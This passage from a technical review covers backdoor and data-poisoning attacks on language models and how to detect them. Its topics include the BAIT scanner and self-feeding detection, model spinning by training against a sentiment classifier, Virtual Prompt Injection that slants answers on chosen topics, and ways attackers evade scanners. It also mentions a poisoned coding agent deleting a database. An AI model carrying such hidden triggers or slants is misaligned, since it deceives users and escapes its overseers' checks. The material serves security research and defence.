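ConfGuard and the backward test can catch a backdoor only after someone has triggered it. A company that wants to check a downloaded model before using it could search for the trigger, but a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's allows about 127 trillion strings of three tokens. In image classifiers, optimization can replace brute force because small changes to the pixels bring the search steadily closer to the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the same search on a large language model swings back and forth without settling. The defender usually doesn't know the payload either, so has no target to optimize for.

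BAIT, which Guangyu Shen and co-authors presented in 2025, searches for the payload and leaves the trigger unknown. This is called target inversion. The scanner takes a set of clean prompts and forces the model to begin its answer to each of them with the same token. It then looks at which token comes next, averaging the probabilities over the n prompts:

q(next token) = (1/n) × Σ p(next token | prompt i, tokens so far)

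The scanner builds a candidate payload starting from each token in the vocabulary. It adds the token with the highest average, then repeats the calculation to choose the next one.

Most forced tokens do not lead to a consistent continuation. After "The", for example, the next words depend on whether the prompt is about cooking or tax law, so the average probability of any one next token across prompts is low. If the forced token is the first token of a hidden payload, the model continues with the same words after every prompt, and the averages stay high to the end. BAIT reports this string as the likely target and flags the model. When two or more next tokens have similar averages, BAIT follows several of them to avoid choosing the wrong one because of a small sample of prompts.

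With 20 prompts and GPT-2's vocabulary, the first step takes about a million next-token predictions. That is a lot for one model but feasible, because most candidates drop out early.

BAIT depends on a gap in the backdoored model's training. Clean examples teach the model not to start the payload without the trigger, but they don't teach it to stop once the payload has started, because no clean answer begins that way. The model therefore needs the trigger only to produce the first token, and BAIT supplies that token directly.

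BAIT therefore assumes that the payload is a fixed string of more than one token and that the model will complete it without the trigger. The defender also needs access to token probabilities, as Hasan and Hossain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They add that an attacker who knows about BAIT can train the model so that the beginning of the payload no longer leads to the rest.

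Ordinary language contains fixed strings too. A clean model that has written "Once upon" will almost certainly continue with "a time", so a scanner has to separate payloads from set phrases by their length or by having a person read them.

### BAIT in the TrojAI programme

The most extensive tests of backdoor scanners come from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. NIST, the US standards institute, hosted the public leaderboard.

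Guangyu Shen was on one of the teams, and Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT ranked first on the round 19 leaderboard. They also summarize the original BAIT paper, which covered 153 language models of eight designs and six types of attack. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the other methods that Shen and co-authors tested. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

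ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. A company checking a single model still has to choose a cut-off, and one that worked on the test models may not work on a model trained differently.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) are much less optimistic about the field than one would expect from BAIT's scores. They found that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, particularly as models grew larger, and their chapter on it includes the work of Shen's team on language models. But they also describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, for which traditional detection is obsolete and requires too much computation. Their reasons include the number of possible inputs and newer triggers such as abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

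Both judgements can be right, because BAIT's scores apply to the kinds of backdoor it was tested on. Reese and colleagues found that detectors in general transferred poorly, and that moving a method from images to language took substantial work.

They also describe natural trojans, weaknesses that a model develops when it learns a false shortcut from clean data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Someone could exploit such a shortcut much as they would a planted trigger, so a scanner that reports one has found a real fault, even though no attacker planted it. This makes it harder to define a false positive.

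Two papers on new attacks report cases that BAIT missed. In *bi-GRPO* (2025), BAIT classified a backdoored Llama 2 model as clean when the harmful answers varied with the request. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT flagged neither the models with backdoors triggered by input length nor the clean models. Attackers' own tests of a defence deserve some caution, but the *bi-GRPO* result is expected under BAIT's assumptions, because forcing a first token cannot reveal a common continuation if the triggered answers have no words in common.

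### Letting the model supply its own trigger

Hasan and Hossain looked for a less demanding test that needs only the model's text. Their method, self-feeding, starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then sends each answer back to the model as the next prompt. The model has no memory of earlier steps. They hope its answers will drift towards the data it was fine-tuned on and eventually contain a trigger.

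Researchers planted backdoors in six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The payloads were fixed labels for eleven kinds of attack, such as data theft or surveillance. The researchers ran 20 prompts on each model for up to ten steps. For comparison, they also sent each prompt ten times unchanged.

| | Self-feeding | Same prompt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoored models found** | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
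| **Successful pairs of prompt and model** | 23 of 120 (19.2%) | 1 of 120 (0.8%) |
| **False alarms on clean models** | 2 of 120 pairs | 0 of 120 pairs |

Most prompts failed, but a defender needs only one to work on each model. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of exposing a backdoor, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice, the prompts may well not be independent. None of the 20 worked on Gemma-3, the model that self-feeding missed, and it is unclear whether more prompts would have helped.

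One prompt asked for help with lost credentials, and most of the backdoor examples were about stealing credentials, although Hasan and Hossain say that none of the prompts resembled a trigger. The credentials prompt immediately set off the backdoor in Mistral and accounted for the only success of the repeated-prompt test. Self-feeding would still have detected all five models without it.

One of Mistral's conversations began with a question about the Python programming language and soon became a series of short offers of help. At step 8 the model wrote that it needed database credentials, and at step 9 it answered that message with a payload. A model normally writes only the assistant's half of a conversation. Hasan and Hossain argue that the method worked because a model starts to write what a user would write when its own answer comes back in the user's place. In their training data, 80%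 of the users' messages were triggers.

The study's main weakness is that the attacker poisoned 1,600 of the 2,000 training examples, while Hasan and Hossain put realistic rates at 1% to 3%. They did not test such rates, and they expect that detection could be much worse. If triggers made up 1% of the users' messages, a model imitating a user would mostly write harmless questions.

The defender also needs a way to recognize the payload. Self-feeding requires no list of triggers, but Hasan and Hossain checked the answers against keywords for the attacks they had planted. This check caused both false alarms, when a clean Llama model mentioned surveillance cameras in one conversation and invented a science-fiction story about surveillance in another. Stopping after four steps removed both errors and still exposed five models, but that cutoff was chosen after seeing the results.

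To detect a backdoor that makes answers about a company more favourable, a defender has to compare groups of outputs, because searching for keywords would not help.

### Weaker signals in agents

Wang and colleagues chose their script payload with agents in mind, but they tested it in single answers of at most 50 tokens. A working agent plans, searches its memory, calls a tool and reads the result, and it often repeats these steps several times.

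In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether token probabilities still reveal an attack under these conditions. They attacked agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites and drove a simulated car, then compared the average probability of the tokens in the attacker's target with that of the other tokens.

Even when the attacks succeeded, the target tokens had only slightly higher probabilities on average, and the difference varied from task to task. In one attack, a coding agent based on GPT-4o-mini with poisoned entries in its memory did what the attacker wanted, such as deleting a database, in 98.0% of triggered cases. Its success rate on its actual task was 56.7%, compared with 59.0% without the attack, so its ordinary performance showed little sign of the attack.

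Feng and colleagues think the signal weakens because the harmful action may come several steps after the trigger, with normal reasoning and tool results in between. Another possible explanation is that they inserted the triggers into plans, memories and tool results while the agents were running. A model can follow a poisoned note in its memory without ever having seen the target in training, so there is no reason to expect a sequence lock.

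Their result therefore does not show that ConfGuard would miss a command an attacker had trained into an agent's model. They used CleanGen's analysis of individual token probabilities and did not count unbroken runs. Nobody in these studies tested ConfGuard's rule on a trained backdoor in a working agent.

False alarms could be a problem with agents even if the rule catches the payload. Agents write tool calls in rigid formats and copy file names and addresses from earlier steps, and both produce long stretches of near-certain tokens. The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean ten-step task has about a 40% chance of at least one.

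## Shifting the distribution by training against a second model

An attacker who wants every summary about a company to be favourable can't copy one fixed answer into the training examples, because each article needs its own summary. Model spinning instead trains the generator on ordinary articles and summaries while a second model, such as a sentiment classifier, scores its output. The attacker must control the training, for example by running it for a customer or tampering with the training code.

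### The missing examples

If the target is a politician new to public life, few articles mention the name, and nobody has written a collection of favourable summaries of those articles. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the attacker would have to write the summaries by hand. Generating them automatically would require a program that turns any article into a favourable summary, which is what the attacker is trying to build.

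This was a serious obstacle in 2021, but it is smaller now that a capable chat model can write slanted text on request. Das and colleagues describe attacks that get their training answers this way. Model spinning is less demanding because the second model only has to recognize slanted text, not write it.

### Words on one side, probabilities on the other

The training program uses derivatives to calculate how a small change to each of the generator's parameters would affect the loss, then moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. To train for positive sentiment, the attacker therefore needs a sentiment score that responds to small changes in the generator.

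A sentiment classifier takes tokens as input, but a generator in training produces a list of probabilities for each position in the text. Giving the classifier the most likely token at each position leaves the generator without a useful gradient. If "said" has a probability of 0.30 and "announced" has 0.20, raising "announced" to 0.21 leaves "said" in the text and the sentiment score unchanged. The derivative is zero, so it doesn't indicate that "announced" would have been the better choice. Beam search has the same problem.

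### Pseudo-words

The solution uses the first step of the classifier's own computation. A language model looks up each incoming token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov skip the lookup and give the classifier a weighted average of all the embeddings in its table, using the generator's probabilities as the weights:

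pseudo-word = Σ p(token) × embedding(token)

If the generator gives "good" a probability of 0.6 and "bad" 0.4, the pseudo-word lies between the embeddings of the two words, slightly closer to "good". It matches no real word, but it moves smoothly as the probabilities change. The classifier takes one pseudo-word for each position and returns a probability that the text is positive. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, and its derivative passes back through the classifier to the generator's logits.

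The attacker freezes the classifier and trains only the generator. If both were trained, training could lower the loss by making the classifier label everything positive.

A simplified case shows why this tends to favour words that fit the context. Suppose the classifier just averaged a fixed score s for each word. The derivative of the average score with respect to a word's logit would then be

p × (s − average score)

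In the earlier five-word example, the average score under the clean model was −0.10. The derivative is 0.20 × 1.10, or 0.22, for "announced" and 0.25 × (−0.90), or about −0.23, for "warned". A cheerful word that makes no sense in the sentence might have a probability of 0.0001, which gives a derivative of only 0.00011. The first training steps therefore mostly move probability among words that were already fairly likely. A real classifier scores the words together, though, and an unlikely word can still become likely over thousands of steps.

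The method also needs the two models to divide text into tokens in nearly the same way. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used RoBERTa classifiers, which share 98% of GPT-2's tokens but only 40% of the German-English translator's and 33% of the Russian-English translator's. They say the smaller overlap caused a loss of content and hurt both the translation and the meta-task.

### How far the classifier can be trusted

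A sentiment classifier is trained on real text, without pseudo-words. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in diffusion language models, which start from a blank text and fill in several words at a time. They used a scoring model's feedback to steer generators with about 7 billion parameters. This is an ordinary alignment technique and involved no backdoor.

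They argue that the feedback is reliable only when a blend is close to the embedding of some real token. A blend is close when the generator puts nearly all its probability on one token, and it moves away from every real token's embedding as the probabilities spread out. They therefore mix in the embedding of a sampled real token, giving it more weight where the probabilities are more spread out. This worked better than the earlier methods they tested, although they note that plain blends still give useful feedback.

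This is a problem for model spinning because the classifier's feedback is probably least reliable where several words would fit, which is where an attacker has the most freedom. A sequence of blends may also score well with the classifier even though the words the generator eventually picks would not.

### Four aims in one loss

Sentiment is only one of the attacker's requirements, since the model must still summarize and must behave normally without the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov therefore combine four terms, shown here for positive spin on summaries:

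| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **Main task** | Match the human-written summary (weight α) | Match the human-written summary (weight α/c) |
| **Meta-task** | Make the classifier answer "negative" (weight (1 − α)/c) | Make the classifier answer "positive" (weight 1 − α) |

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between summarizing and sentiment. The constant c reduces the weight of two balancing terms, one for the main task when the trigger is present and one for the opposite sentiment when it is absent. In the main summarization experiments, c was 4 and an algorithm chose α automatically.

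The triggered examples are copies of ordinary ones, with the trigger replacing a name that occurs in both the article and its summary. The rest of the summary is unchanged, so training on it keeps the generator's output close to the article's content, while training against the classifier makes positive words more likely. In an earlier variant, the trigger appeared only in the article, and the model learned never to mention it in a summary. That would be of little use to an attacker who wants to promote a name. The variant also lowered the share of positive summaries from 65.3% to 60.5%.

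The aims conflict when the trigger is present, because the human-written summary may be negative. They also conflict slightly when the trigger is absent, because the fourth term rewards negative summaries, while an attacker who wants to stay hidden would want the model to keep its usual mix of positive and negative ones.

### Main results

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the method on summarization, free text generation and translation. The summarizer was BART-base, with 140 million parameters, and most of the tests used XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. The text generator was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the translation models had about 75 million. The researchers aimed to keep each run under 24 hours on a single graphics card.

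They compared the original model with the spun one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. (Their detection method uses a similar comparison.) The "target share" is the percentage of outputs that the classifier gave the attacker's label.

| Task and target | Quality, original model | Quality, spun model with trigger | Target share, original model | Target share, spun model without trigger | Target share, spun model with trigger |
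|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **XSum, positive** | 41.7 ROUGE-1 | 40.2 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| **XSum, toxic** | 41.7 ROUGE-1 | 40.3 | 31.3% | 31.3% | 48.9% |
| **XSum, implies "success"** | 41.7 ROUGE-1 | 38.8 | 14.6% | 15.0% | 43.4% |
| **GPT-2, positive** | 26.3 perplexity | 29.4 | 48.3% | 34.8% | 94.4% |
| **German to English, sentiment** | 39.4 BLEU | 32.1 | 31.2% | 31.5% | 53.6% |
| **Russian to English, sentiment** | 29.7 BLEU | 25.2 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 48.1% |

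On XSum, positive spin lowered the summarizer's ROUGE-1 score by 1.5 points, or less than 4%. The share of positive summaries rose by 24.1 points, but more than a third were still not positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say this is because the effect depends on where the trigger occurs in the article, which the attacker does not control, and because some articles have no summary that is both coherent and positive. One test article reported that a lion had escaped from a South African park a week after another lion killed a tourist. The positive model's summary called the lion "badass" but was otherwise close to the original model's.

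In the first version of their paper, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov expected positive spin to be harder than negative spin because the news leans negative. Negative spin later raised the share of negative summaries by 14.8 points, to 73.6%. This was 36% of the possible increase, compared with 41% for positive spin, so the expected difference did not appear.

The toxicity classifier labeled 31.3% of the original model's summaries of BBC news toxic, so the spun model's 48.9% cannot mean that half of its summaries were abusive. When the target was insults, the share labeled insulting rose by 13.4 points to 21.4%. One such summary called an escaped lion lazy and was otherwise ordinary.

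The entailment classifier judges whether one text implies another, and here the second text was the single word "success" or "disaster". The share of summaries that implied "disaster" rose by 38.3 points, the largest gain on XSum. Both published examples for "success" contain the word itself, one of them in the phrase "a success story for a lion", so a string match would have found them. Training against an entailment classifier could in principle make a model support an argument without using any particular word.

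The BLEU score for German translation fell by 19%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute this mainly to short inputs, in which changing one word can alter the whole meaning. They also could not use the better way of inserting triggers, because the input and output are in different languages. One of the published translations describes a lion as "disgraced", which has no basis in the source text. A given input has fewer acceptable translations than summaries, so the attacker has fewer outputs to choose from.

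### Results on other collections of text

The paper describes a typical gain of 20% to 30%, but this holds only for some datasets. Positive spin gave these results with the same summarizer trained on other collections:

| Dataset | ROUGE-1: original, spun with trigger | Positive: original | Positive: spun without trigger | Positive: spun with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAMSum (chat dialogues)** | 48.0, 46.5 | 52.3% | 50.7% | 75.8% |
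| **CNN/DailyMail (news)** | 42.2, 40.8 | 42.7% | 40.2% | 54.3% |
| **BIGPATENT (patents)** | 40.1, 39.9 | 83.6% | 44.3% | 91.7% |
| **Newsroom (news)** | 38.6, 35.0 | 48.9% | 48.4% | 51.3% |

The attack failed in practice on Newsroom, where the model lost 3.7 points of ROUGE-1 and gained only 2.5 points of positive sentiment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do not explain why.

The patent model's apparent success with the trigger mostly reflects the original model, which already wrote positive summaries 83.6% of the time. The trigger added only 8.1 percentage points, while the share of positive summaries without the trigger fell by 39.3 points. Most of the difference between triggered and ordinary summaries therefore came from making the ordinary ones less positive. GPT-2 showed a smaller effect of the same kind, a fall of 13.5 points on text without the trigger.

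The likely cause is the fourth term of the loss, which rewards the opposite sentiment on clean inputs. The toxicity classifier has no "non-toxic" label, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left this term out of the toxicity experiments, and the share of toxic summaries for inputs without the trigger stayed at 31.3%.

A shift like this matters to the attacker because most users never enter the trigger. ROUGE-1 on clean patents fell by only 0.7 points, so a routine quality check would probably miss the shift. But someone could notice it without knowing the trigger by comparing the sentiment of the model's patent summaries with that of another summarizer's.

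### When the same word keeps coming back

GPT-2 had the largest increase in positive sentiment, to 94.4%, and perplexity rose by only 12%. The samples are much worse than one would expect from these figures. The two published samples use "fantastic" seven times between them, including in the sentence "They are being fantastic", and one refers to lions "recovering from an epidemic of subletting".

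Perplexity did not reveal this because Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured it on human-written news articles. The spun model could still predict those articles almost as well as before, but that does not measure the quality of the text it writes.

The repetition also makes the two designs less distinct. The attacker never chose "fantastic" as a payload, and the model could use any positive word. But if one word raises the classifier's score in nearly every context, strong enough training will favour it there. An investigator could then search for that word much as they would for a fixed string. The summarizer had similar failures. According to the first version of the paper, some of its summaries were strings of positive words unrelated to the article.

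### Plausible summaries with invented facts

More often, a spun summary reads well but contains something untrue. For example, the £1.5bn price in the Michelin summary does not appear in the article, which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reprint. The article puts the acquired firm's annual sales at £28 million, so the invented price is more than fifty times that.

The article about Livingston was written before a general election, but the summary spun towards "success" called the area one of the success stories of Labour's victory in that election. The summary with positive sentiment put the town on the River Clyde, which the article never mentions.

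The spin may not be responsible for all such errors, because the original summarizer also made mistakes. For example, the original summarizer placed the lion's park in the north-east of South Africa, when the article says it is near Beaufort West, in the south-west. Nobody counted the factual errors in the two sets of summaries, so it is unknown how many the spin adds.

The sentiment results have a similar gap, because the classifier used to train the generator also scored its output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, note that a language model trained against a scoring model can learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. Scoring the output with a second, independent classifier would have been a simple check for this. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test the text on human readers either, and they leave it to future work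 to study whether people would find it believable or persuasive.

### Removing the balancing terms

The clearest evidence of what keeps a spun model working comes from weakening the two balancing terms. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did this for positive summaries on XSum, with α either fixed or chosen by the algorithm. The figures below are for α = 0.3 and for automatic α. At a weight of 1/4, each balancing term counts a quarter as much as its corresponding main term.

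| Weight of the balancing terms | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed α: ROUGE-1 with trigger** | 39.9 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| **Fixed α: positive with trigger** | 50.5% | 56.3% | 63.9% | 67.8% | 74.5% | 100.0% |
| **Automatic α: ROUGE-1 with trigger** | 41.7 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 1.8 |
| **Automatic α: positive with trigger** | 43.1% | 55.5% | 65.3% | 55.8% | 58.6% | 99.5% |
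| **Automatic α: positive without trigger** | 21.7% | 32.8% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 40.9% | 40.8% |

With the terms removed, the classifier rated practically every triggered output as positive, so the attack succeeded at its meta-task. But the outputs shared almost no words with the human-written summaries and were no longer summaries. On clean articles the same model still scored 41.5 on ROUGE-1, so a tester without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

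Removing both terms did not make clean summaries more positive either. Their positive share was 40.8%, compared with 41.2% for the original model. In this experiment, training on the ordinary summaries was enough to keep the spin away from clean inputs. The term that rewards the opposite sentiment appears to have been unnecessary, and at full weight it did harm. With automatic α, a weight of 1 produced a 21-point gap between triggered and clean summaries, but this was because the clean summaries turned negative, while the triggered ones were barely more positive than the original model's.

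The term that keeps triggered summaries close to the human-written ones seems essential, but it needs surprisingly little weight. With α fixed at 0.3 and the balancing terms at 1/16, it had about one thirty-seventh of the weight of the positive sentiment term, and ROUGE-1 was still 33.7. The shape of the loss probably explains this. Once the classifier is 99% sure that a text is positive, the sentiment loss is only 0.01 and can't fall much further. But if the generator gives a word of the human-written summary a probability of one in a million, the loss for that word alone is 13.8.

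Two problems in the same paper arose because the classifier scored tokens that the main-task loss didn't cover. Short texts in a batch end with blank padding tokens. If the classifier reads them, the generator can earn a positive label by filling the blanks with positive words, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had to hide them from the classifier. They also tried spinning a model during its general pre-training, when the main task covers only a few masked words in each text. The model quickly degenerated when the classifier scored the whole output, so they had to restrict the classifier to the masked words. Some of the slant then carried over to summarizers trained from that model.

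### Strength against fidelity

Other researchers had seen the same collapse without any backdoor. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) includes samples from a model trained for positive sentiment with no penalty for departing from natural language. The samples consist of phrases such as "easily easily easily!", and the sentiment model rated them 99.97% positive on average.

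Korbak and colleagues explain that if training only maximizes a score, the best possible generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Any probability on a lower-scoring text would reduce the average score. Even if a perfect sentiment classifier gave the score, the generator would do best by producing the single most positive text for every input. An attacker who trains for sentiment alone therefore ends up with something close to a fixed-output backdoor.

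The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence and multiplied by a number β. The best generator then has the probabilities

new probability = original probability × exp(score / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The five-word example used this formula with 1/β equal to 0.7. In its article about a product recall, "warned" had a clean probability of 0.90 and remained the likeliest word after the shift, at 0.69. If 1/β rises to 3, "warned" drops to 0.02 and "announced" rises to 0.98. The model then writes the favourable word even though the article is about a warning.

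A smaller β therefore strengthens the effect and makes the output depend less on context. Korbak and colleagues note that staying close to the original model almost always lowers the score somewhat. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such a penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. Model spinning uses human-written summaries instead of the penalty, so the formula does not predict its exact output, but the trade-off is the same. In the rows for fixed α, each gain in positive sentiment came with a loss of ROUGE-1.

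The trade-off between positive sentiment and ROUGE-1 also appears across triggers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained 15 positive summarizers, each with a different name or phrase as its trigger. Seven reached 68% to 71% positive, with ROUGE-1 between 39.3 and 39.7. Another seven reached only 49% to 53%, with ROUGE-1 between 40.8 and 41.0. The last was in between on both measures. Both groups contained common and rare names, so a name's frequency in the news did not explain its group. None of the three invented names was in the less positive group.

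When training continued to 300,000 steps, ROUGE-1 with the trigger recovered to 41.8, but the share of positive summaries fell to 49%, only 9 points above the share without the trigger. This may be because the generator kept learning from the human-written summaries, most of which were not positive. An attacker who wants both a strong slant and a good summarizer may therefore have to stop training early.

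### What small models from 2021 can establish

All these generators had between 74 million and 406 million parameters, far fewer than today's chat models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own comparison does not support their suspicion that larger models would give better results. In that comparison, BART-large, with 406 million parameters, reached 61.0% positive summaries and lost 2.2 points of ROUGE-1, while the smaller BART-base reached 65.8% and lost only 1.5 points. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and tuning may matter more than size, since BART-large had reached only 51% in the first version of the paper.

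A larger model might write spun text without repeating "fantastic" or inventing prices, because its better command of the language gives it more ways to say something favourable. It might also be better at finding text that the classifier wrongly rates as positive. The 2021 experiments cannot settle this, but they show that the method works in principle and that a generator can learn to link a slant to a name without training on any slanted examples.

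Later work used parts of the idea. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) used altered pictures to steer models that answer questions about images, such as LLaVA, towards a chosen sentiment or political bias while keeping their answers relevant. The method did not change the model, so it was not a backdoor. Work by Tejaswi and colleagues suggests that passing blended embeddings to a scoring model remains practical with 7 billion parameters, though they did not use it to plant a trigger.

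In 2026, Das and colleagues planted bias in larger models but had difficulty making the output more positive, even though they assumed an attacker who fully controls training. They trained on biased examples rather than against a classifier, so their result does not show how well model spinning would work on the same models.

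## Shifts learned from poisoned examples, and mixed designs

Model spinning adds a classifier to the training code because there was no collection of slanted texts to train on. By 2023, an attacker could create such a collection by asking a chat model for slanted answers to ordinary questions. The attacker then adds these answers to a dataset that someone else uses for training.

A second model is still involved, but it is used only before training begins, which removes several difficulties. The training examples contain real words, so the attacker needs neither pseudo-words nor two models that divide text into tokens the same way. No classifier scores the victim model, so the victim can't learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes. The attacker also doesn't have to control the training, and can instead publish a dataset or work as a data annotator. However, the slant in the data is only as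 strong as the second model made it.

### Virtual Prompt Injection

In Virtual Prompt Injection, an attack by Yan and colleagues, the attacker chooses a topic, such as a certain politician, and an instruction, such as to describe that politician negatively. ChatGPT writes questions on the topic, and text-davinci-003 answers each one with the instruction attached. The attacker then deletes the instruction and keeps the question and answer as a poisoned example.

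A model M trained on these pairs should behave as if the instruction were still there, but only for questions on the topic:

M(question) = answer to the question plus the instruction, if the question is on the topic

M(question) = answer to the question alone, otherwise

The instruction is "virtual" because it appears in neither the training data nor the user's input, so nobody can find the attack by searching for the instruction.

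Ordinary training is all this needs, because with enough examples the victim model's loss is lowest when it copies the distribution of the model that wrote the answers. If that writer follows Bayes' rule, its distribution is

P(answer | question, instruction) = P(answer | question) × P(instruction | question, answer) / P(instruction | question)

Therefore, the more an answer reads like something written under the instruction, the more likely it becomes, while an answer the writer would never give keeps a probability of zero. The formula has the same form as the reweighting by exp(score / β) in the previous section, with the logarithm of the second factor as the score. Real models follow Bayes' rule only roughly, but this reweighting is why a written instruction can replace a classifier.

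### Sentiment by topic

In the main experiments, Yan and colleagues replaced 520 of Alpaca's 52,000 training examples, or 1%, with poisoned ones. The actual instruction was to make the sentiment "subtly" more negative or positive, where appropriate. They then asked 200 new questions on each topic and had ChatGPT rate the sentiment of the answers and GPT-4 rate their quality from 1 to 10.

| Topic and direction | Target sentiment: clean model | Target sentiment: poisoned model | Quality: clean | Quality: poisoned |
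|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joe Biden, negative** | 0.0% | 44.5% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| **OpenAI, negative** | 6.0% | 72.0% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| **Abortion, negative** | 10.0% | 32.0% | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| **Joe Biden, positive** | 82.5% | 93.0% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| **OpenAI, positive** | 82.0% | 97.0% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| **Abortion, positive** | 35.5% | 73.0% | 7.4 | 6.7 |

When the poisoned model's teacher, text-davinci-003, was openly given the negative instruction, 44.0% of its answers on Biden, 76.5% on OpenAI and 34.0% on abortion were negative. The poisoned model's results were within five points of each figure. Clean Alpaca, openly given the same instruction, reached only 11.0%, 21.0% and 25.5%. Poisoning therefore made the small model give negative answers more often, without an open instruction, than it had with one before poisoning.

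The gains in positive sentiment look small because the clean model was already positive about Biden and OpenAI. Positive steering achieved 58% to 83% of the largest possible increase, and negative steering achieved 24% to 70%. Das and colleagues found positive bias harder to induce than negative bias, but much of the difference here comes from the clean model's starting sentiment.

It took very few poisoned examples to shift the answers about Biden. With 26 examples, 26% of the answers were negative. With 52, 40% were, and beyond 520 the share stopped rising. Yan and colleagues suggest that it levelled off because some questions called for a plain fact, such as which president Biden had served under, and others for his key achievements. A fixed-output backdoor would have produced the same words for both kinds of question.

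Little of the slant spread to other subjects. Steering against Biden raised the share of negative answers about Kamala Harris by 1.5 points and about Donald Trump by 0.5. The largest spillover was from OpenAI to DeepMind, a rival AI laboratory. Negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. The poisoned models scored 5.0 to 5.2 for quality on general questions, close to the clean model's 5.1.

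Using a larger model did not protect against the attack. In a separate series with a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning, the share of negative answers about Biden rose steadily from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion.

### No single string to memorize

The other payload in the study was a fixed line of Python code. Both attacks used 520 poisoned examples and three passes over the data, so the model trained on the line of code about 1,560 times but on each slanted answer only three times, as often as on any clean example.

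The slanted answers are all critical, but they share no wording. One criticizes a health plan and another a speech. At each position, several next words occur in the training answers, so the model lowers its loss by spreading its probability over all of them. Every example reinforces a preference for critical words over friendly ones. Nothing in this training pushes the model toward the long run of near-certain tokens that ConfGuard looks for.

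The repeated line was harder to learn. Poisoning had little effect until 0.5% of the data, or 260 examples, contained the line, and at 1% the line appeared in only 39.6% of the test programs. Yan and colleagues point out that the line could go anywhere in a program and was unrelated to the task. The model had to learn where to start writing it, which may be harder than learning the line itself.

The amount of competing clean data also differed. Alpaca's original training set contained 131 Python questions but only seven instructions that mentioned Biden. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the line appeared in 17.1% of programs when those 131 questions were present and in 29.3% when they were absent. The experiment therefore cannot show that slants are generally easier to plant than strings.

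### Filtering the training data

Once the attacker has deleted the instruction from a poisoned pair, the answer no longer quite fits the question, and a defender can look for this mismatch. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every training example, kept only those above a quality threshold, and trained Alpaca on what remained. Several of them had helped design this filter to improve training data.

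| Topic and direction | Quality lost by the poisoned model | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left, of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, negative** | 2.6 | 0.03% | 3 |
| **Joe Biden, negative** | 2.0 | 0.15% | 14 |
| **OpenAI, positive** | 1.0 | 0.13% | 12 |
| **Abortion, negative** | 1.0 | 0.70% | 64 |
| **Abortion, positive** | 0.7 | 0.90% | 83 |
| **Joe Biden, positive** | 0.7 | 1.14% | 106 |

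The last column is an approximation calculated from the rates and the size of the filtered data. The filter removed nearly all the poisoned examples when the slant had badly damaged the answers. For praise of Biden, it did no better than random deletion, removing 80% of the poisoned examples and 82% of all the data.

Yan and colleagues conclude that filtering greatly reduces the poisoning rate. This is true of four of the seven attacks they tested, including the line-of-code attack, but they acknowledge that filtering worked less well against the other three. It also requires the defender to discard more than four-fifths of the training set.

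Asking the model to avoid bias worked even less well. Including a request for an accurate and unbiased answer with every question had almost no effect on the sentiment of Alpaca's answers. In a poisoned GPT-3.5, the request lowered the share of negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but the clean model gave negative answers only 0.5% of the time.

### What is fixed and what is free

The line-of-code example mixes the two designs, since the attacker fixes one line and leaves the rest of the program to the model. Many payloads fix only part of the output like this, and the table orders some of them by how much of the wording the attacker dictates.

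| Payload | What is fixed | What is free | How the attacker checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A hostile phrase** | The whole output | Nothing | String search |
| **A link or brand name** | One short string | The rest of the answer | String search |
| **A needless refusal** | That the model declines | The reason and the wording | A second model |
| **Insecure code** | That a flaw exists | The program and, within limits, the flaw | A code scanner or an expert |
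| **A slanted opinion** | The direction of the sentiment | All the wording | A second model |
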